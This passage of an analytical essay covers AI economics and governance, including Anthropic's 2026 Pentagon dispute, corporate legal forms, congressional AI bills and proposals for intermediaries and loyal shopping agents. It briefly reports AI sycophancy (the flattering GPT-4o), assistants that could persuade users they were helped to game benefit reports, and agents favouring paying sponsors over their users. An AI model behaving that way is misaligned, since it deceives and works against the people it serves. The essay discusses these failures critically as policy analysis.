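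O'Neill and colleagues also compared how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how easily machines could do them. The easiest jobs to automate tended to be the least satisfying according to estimates from 2013, but that pattern had weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023. O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose using AI for work people dislike and paying for a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one. But someone would have to decide which work people dislike, and people disagree about that. A ban on AI accountants, for example, would protect accountants who love their work but frustrate those who would rather do something else.

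Growth may not be what makes AI dangerous. O'Neill and colleagues worry that a growth economy would train AI to pursue growth, but developers train models on tasks, ratings and sometimes sales, and few developers care about GDP. Competition could become fiercer without growth, because a company could then expand only by taking business from another. O'Neill and colleagues' proposals on ownership address this competition better than ending growth does. No country has tried their whole programme, so their claim that it would greatly reduce the risks is untested.

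Rivalry between states is an even harder problem for them. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in support of nationalisation, but he expects a government project partly because he wants the United States to beat China, which is another race. An international laboratory would avoid such a race only if the main rivals joined it and could check that nobody was running a secret project.

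Economists have long objected that planners can't do the calculations needed to run an economy. O'Neill and colleagues reply that very capable AI might remove this limit. It could work out several plans for meeting people's needs, and citizens could choose among them by direct vote. But planners also need to know what people want, and people reveal much of this through what they give up to get something. A planning AI would also give great power to whoever controlled it. Friedman's question about how a socialist society could let people campaign for capitalism would still need an answer.

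### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the American government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI, Claude, without restrictions. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that this would exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

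On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to risks such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

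According to Lawfare, the government said that it distrusted Anthropic and that hidden restrictions based on the company's "private view of morality" could endanger soldiers and civilians. This is a serious argument, because citizens elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend them. A company that could switch off a weapon mid-battle because it disliked the war would also have unchecked power. But if a supplier states its terms in advance, the government can buy from someone else. Mass surveillance can also weaken the elections that give a government its authority.

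The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and had denied it a fair process (CNN, quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it may not use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

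On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution.

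On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands until the court acts.

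### How customers and rivals responded

Within hours of the punishment, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in the Pentagon's classified systems, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Someone else was ready to make the deal, as in the vaccine experiments, so Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from getting advanced AI.

Some staff at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, and several technology trade associations filed another. They had their own interests to protect, since the government could treat other companies the same way.

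Many customers also took Anthropic's side. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites estimates from the research company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the top app in Apple's American store. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day in the following week.

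The boycott was smaller than these figures suggest. At the start of March, ChatGPT had about 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude's audience would have doubled if one in 60 ChatGPT users had switched. Customers can therefore give a small company a strong reason to take a stand while doing little harm to the large company they leave.

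It also helped that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. By August it was earning over $65 billion a year, and the contract's $200 million was about 0.3% of that. The wider punishment was much more threatening than the lost sale, so in this case the government put more pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits than the market did. The dispute also supports Friedman's argument for keeping economic and political power apart. Anthropic had other customers and could take the government to court, while the head of a state-owned laboratory could have lost their job.

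But this was one company in an unusually public fight. A supplier that depended on the Pentagon might have given in without anyone knowing. The customers were also reacting to news about weapons and surveillance, and they might not react to a company that lowers wages or slowly makes its users more dependent. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would protect people more reliably, because it would apply to every supplier and to the government.

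### Whether a company's legal form helps

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025. This legal form gives directors some protection if they turn down profitable but harmful work. But an ordinary company can usually refuse a contract too, so in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its legal form probably mattered less than the people running it.

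In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can enforce this balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Users and the public can't sue. A company can also choose a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity, which doesn't commit it to equality or self-determination in particular.

Company rules have a discouraging record so far. Elon Musk's company xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computers. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to make a lot of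 money from their shares, although they may also have trusted Altman more than the board.

A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. This is a stronger protection than a statement of purpose, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Investors and employees can therefore make these arrangements serve profit, even if every director is sincere.

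### What published principles can do

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these address self-determination. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to protect people's ability to think for themselves and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life. Both documents say much less about how evenly AI's profits should be shared.

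When a company publishes its rules for a model, outsiders can compare them with what the model does. But a company with good rules can still train a model badly. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Full-Stack Alignment* also objects that principles written as ordinary text can be too vague to settle new cases. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

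A company can also change its rules when they become expensive. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024. These companies may have had good reasons, such as helping a democracy defend itself, but the public had no vote on either change. Companies would find it much harder to abandon their principles if customers could enforce them by contract.

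### Liability and the bills in Congress

Lawsuits can make it expensive to harm people, and Character.AI changed its service while facing several. But a company may still profit from the harm. Suppose a manipulative feature earns $2 million and does $10 million of damage. If the victims have only a one in ten chance of proving their case, the company expects to pay $1 million and has a financial reason to keep the feature. Courts can correct for this by awarding much larger damages when a company has hidden the harm. But companies can reduce what they expect to pay by making users agree to private arbitration or by lobbying for a cap on damages.

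Liability works best when an identifiable person suffers a loss that a court can measure. Someone whose AI assistant talked them into a ruinous loan might be able to sue, but a voter in a slightly more polarised country can't easily do so, and neither can a worker whose wages fell because a competitor bought better AI.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, as the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Their main differences are:

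- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

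These measures do little for equality of condition, because a model can pass every safety test and still move income from workers to owners. They do more for collective self-determination. People can't govern themselves if they lose control of AI, and limits on the speed of progress would give legislatures time to respond. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help the bystanders whose interests markets don't reflect. But it covers unintended actions, so it may not apply when a model does exactly what its owner wants, like Mark's polarising recommender in Korinek and Balwit's example.

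A government could abuse the power to block models. One that punished Anthropic under a law about supply chains might also punish a company for criticising it by withholding a licence. Congress could reduce that danger by giving the regulator some independence, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The regulator could also end up protecting large companies' profits. Those companies can hire its officials and afford long approval processes, while a small rival or the maker of an open-weight model might give up. Applying the approval rules only to the most powerful models would preserve more competition.

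### Paying AI companies for the benefit they bring

Governments could also change what AI companies get paid for. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "market intermediaries", organisations that would buy services for large groups of people. An intermediary would pay an AI company according to how much its assistant had improved customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A large group could also get better terms than one person can.

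Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant that costs $20 a month. An intermediary instead pays the company $10 for each user who stays, plus $15 for each user who, three months later, says the assistant helped with something they still care about. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways the company could design its assistant.

| Design | Users who stay | Users who report a benefit | Monthly income from subscriptions | Monthly income from the intermediary |
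|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps people chatting | 900 | 300 | $18,000 | $13,500 |
| Helps people carry out their plans | 800 | 600 | $16,000 | $17,000 |
| Keeps people chatting and persuades them it helped | 900 | 700 | $18,000 | $19,500 |

The new contract makes the helpful design more profitable than the one that merely keeps people chatting. But the third design earns the most, because reports of benefit are also only a proxy for actual benefit. This worry is plausible, since some Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly. An intermediary could check reports against outcomes the assistant can't easily influence, such as whether someone finished the course they had planned to take. Such checks would work much less well for friendship or independent thought.

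*Full-Stack Alignment* lists manipulation and the cost of measuring people's wellbeing among the problems still to solve. It suggests that asking people about their values in more depth could help. In one such method, a language model interviews people about what they focus on when they make a difficult choice. Someone who starts with a religious slogan about abortion might, on reflection, care most about a frightened girl being able to talk to a wiser person she trusts. Participants then judge which values are wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its results were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. This is promising for setting goals, but it doesn't show whether paying companies according to those goals would encourage them to cheat.

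Suppliers could also corrupt the intermediary. American health insurers use intermediaries, called pharmacy benefit managers, to bargain with drug companies. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the three largest of favouring expensive insulin because it brought them bigger rebates. A law could bar AI intermediaries from taking money from suppliers and require them to publish how they measure benefit. Intermediaries would still need money from their members, so the poorest people would have little bargaining power unless the government paid for their membership.

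### AI agents that work for the customer

A simpler reform would protect people's right to use an AI agent that shops, compares or filters for them. American laws of the 1930s strengthened unions and set duties for people who advise investors, but did little to help consumers get representation. A good agent could save people a lot of money. Spending on the ticket site StubHub, for example, rose 21% when the site showed its fees only late in the purchase. An agent could compare full prices from the start.

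Companies have often blocked software that helps their users. The app Block Party let Twitter users press one button to block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive post. It closed after Twitter ended its free access. Amazon has used legal and technical barriers against AI agents that shop on its site. It has a reason to block them, because agents don't look at advertisements or buy on impulse. The law could require large companies to let in agents their customers have authorised, subject to reasonable security checks. California already requires businesses to give people their data in a form they can take elsewhere.

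Access isn't enough, because an agent can also act against its user's interests. If a shopper pays $5 a month and a seller offers $50 for steering one purchase, the agent's maker earns as much from that sale as from ten months of subscription. In the earlier flight tests, most models favoured the sponsor. The law could give agents a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, and ban secret commissions. Regulators could enforce this by posing as shoppers and checking whether an agent's advice changes when a seller offers money.

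Loyal agents would directly support personal self-determination, because they would act on their users' plans instead of a seller's. They could also make incomes slightly more equal, because shareholders, who are on average richer than customers, would lose some of the profit from hidden fees. But as Project Deal suggested, people who could pay for stronger agents would probably still get better deals, and loyal agents would not help people who have no money to spend.
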